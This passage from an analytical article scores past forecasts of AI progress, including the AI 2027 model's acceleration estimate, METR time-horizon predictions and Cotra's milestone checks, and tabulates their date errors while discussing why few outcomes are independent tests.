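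Lifland and colleagues similarly think that each point gained on the capability index must recently have been increasing the effect on research by more than earlier points did. The February result used the authors' own estimates of uplift, while the November result used METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, so some of the reversal may come from the difference in measurement.

The group's August model missed badly, having given this result less than a 4% chance even with Kokotajlo's aggressive inputs. One such miss doesn't prove that a model is wrong, because a group that forecasts ten unrelated quantities has a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one result that extreme even if all its forecasts are sound. But acceleration is central to this model, because it determines how quickly later milestones follow, and the group treated the miss as a failure that needed explaining.

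The episode also shows the risk of grading forecasts before the event. In August, Lifland was glad to have set a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder, later than the December 2028 date from the group's old model, and thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November, Lifland expected an AI that could replace human researchers, a harder milestone, to arrive in 2027.

### How few outcomes there are

These misses are easier to compare when all are measured in time. The table's figure for the 24-hour horizon is based on the assumption that the best AI's horizon doubled every 3.6 months after Opus 4.6. At that rate, it would have reached 24 hours in late May.

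| Forecast | Metric | Error in the date | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% on MATH in 2025 | Benchmark score | 3 years too late | Growth rate |
| $16 billion at the end of 2025 | Revenue | 5 months too late | Starting value and growth rate |
| Possible eight-hour horizon by August 2025 | Time horizon | About 6 months too early | Growth rate |
| 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026 | Time horizon | 7 months too late | Growth rate |
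| *AI 2027*'s numbers up to August 2026 | Several | 2 to 5 months too early | Mostly growth rates |
| *AI 2027*'s 1.7x acceleration | Uplift | 5 months too late | Link from capability to speed-up |
| Major open mathematics problem around 2054 | None (expert judgment) | Apparently 28 years too late | Judgment of difficulty |

The two forecasts that were off by years were both about mathematics, and Cotra's other forecasts fit this pattern. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she checked ten predictions about specific tasks and found mathematics well ahead of schedule, while organizing events and making videos were roughly on track. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She also noted that easily specified tasks, like hers, tend to be easier for AI.

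The seven rows contain fewer than seven independent tests. Reasoning models raised benchmark scores, time horizons and probably revenue together, so a forecaster who didn't expect them would have underestimated all three. The record may contain only three or four separate surprises. Even an unbiased forecaster facing three independent surprises would underestimate progress all three times with a probability of one in eight.

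Grading forecasts early also makes forecasters more likely to seem to underestimate progress. A forecast of the best result by a given date is proven too low as soon as a result beats it, but it can't be proven too high until that date. Several of the 2026 forecasts that Todd counts as underestimates were beaten before their deadlines. The same article gives a median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026. Todd thinks this may be too optimistic, but it can't be scored until the year ends.

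There are too few outcomes to rank the metrics reliably. The capability index looks good, but that rests on one forecast that is nearly due and one retrospective test. Revenue looks bad partly because the survey used an old figure. Extending the recent trend would have beaten the experts on METR's 80% horizon in 2026, but the formula and the crowd did about equally well on two of the three benchmarks for 2025.

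Almost none of these outcomes test forecasts of the thresholds forecasters care about most. No company has yet reached the Automated Coder threshold, so a forecaster could predict every metric correctly up to that point and still be wrong by years about when it arrives.
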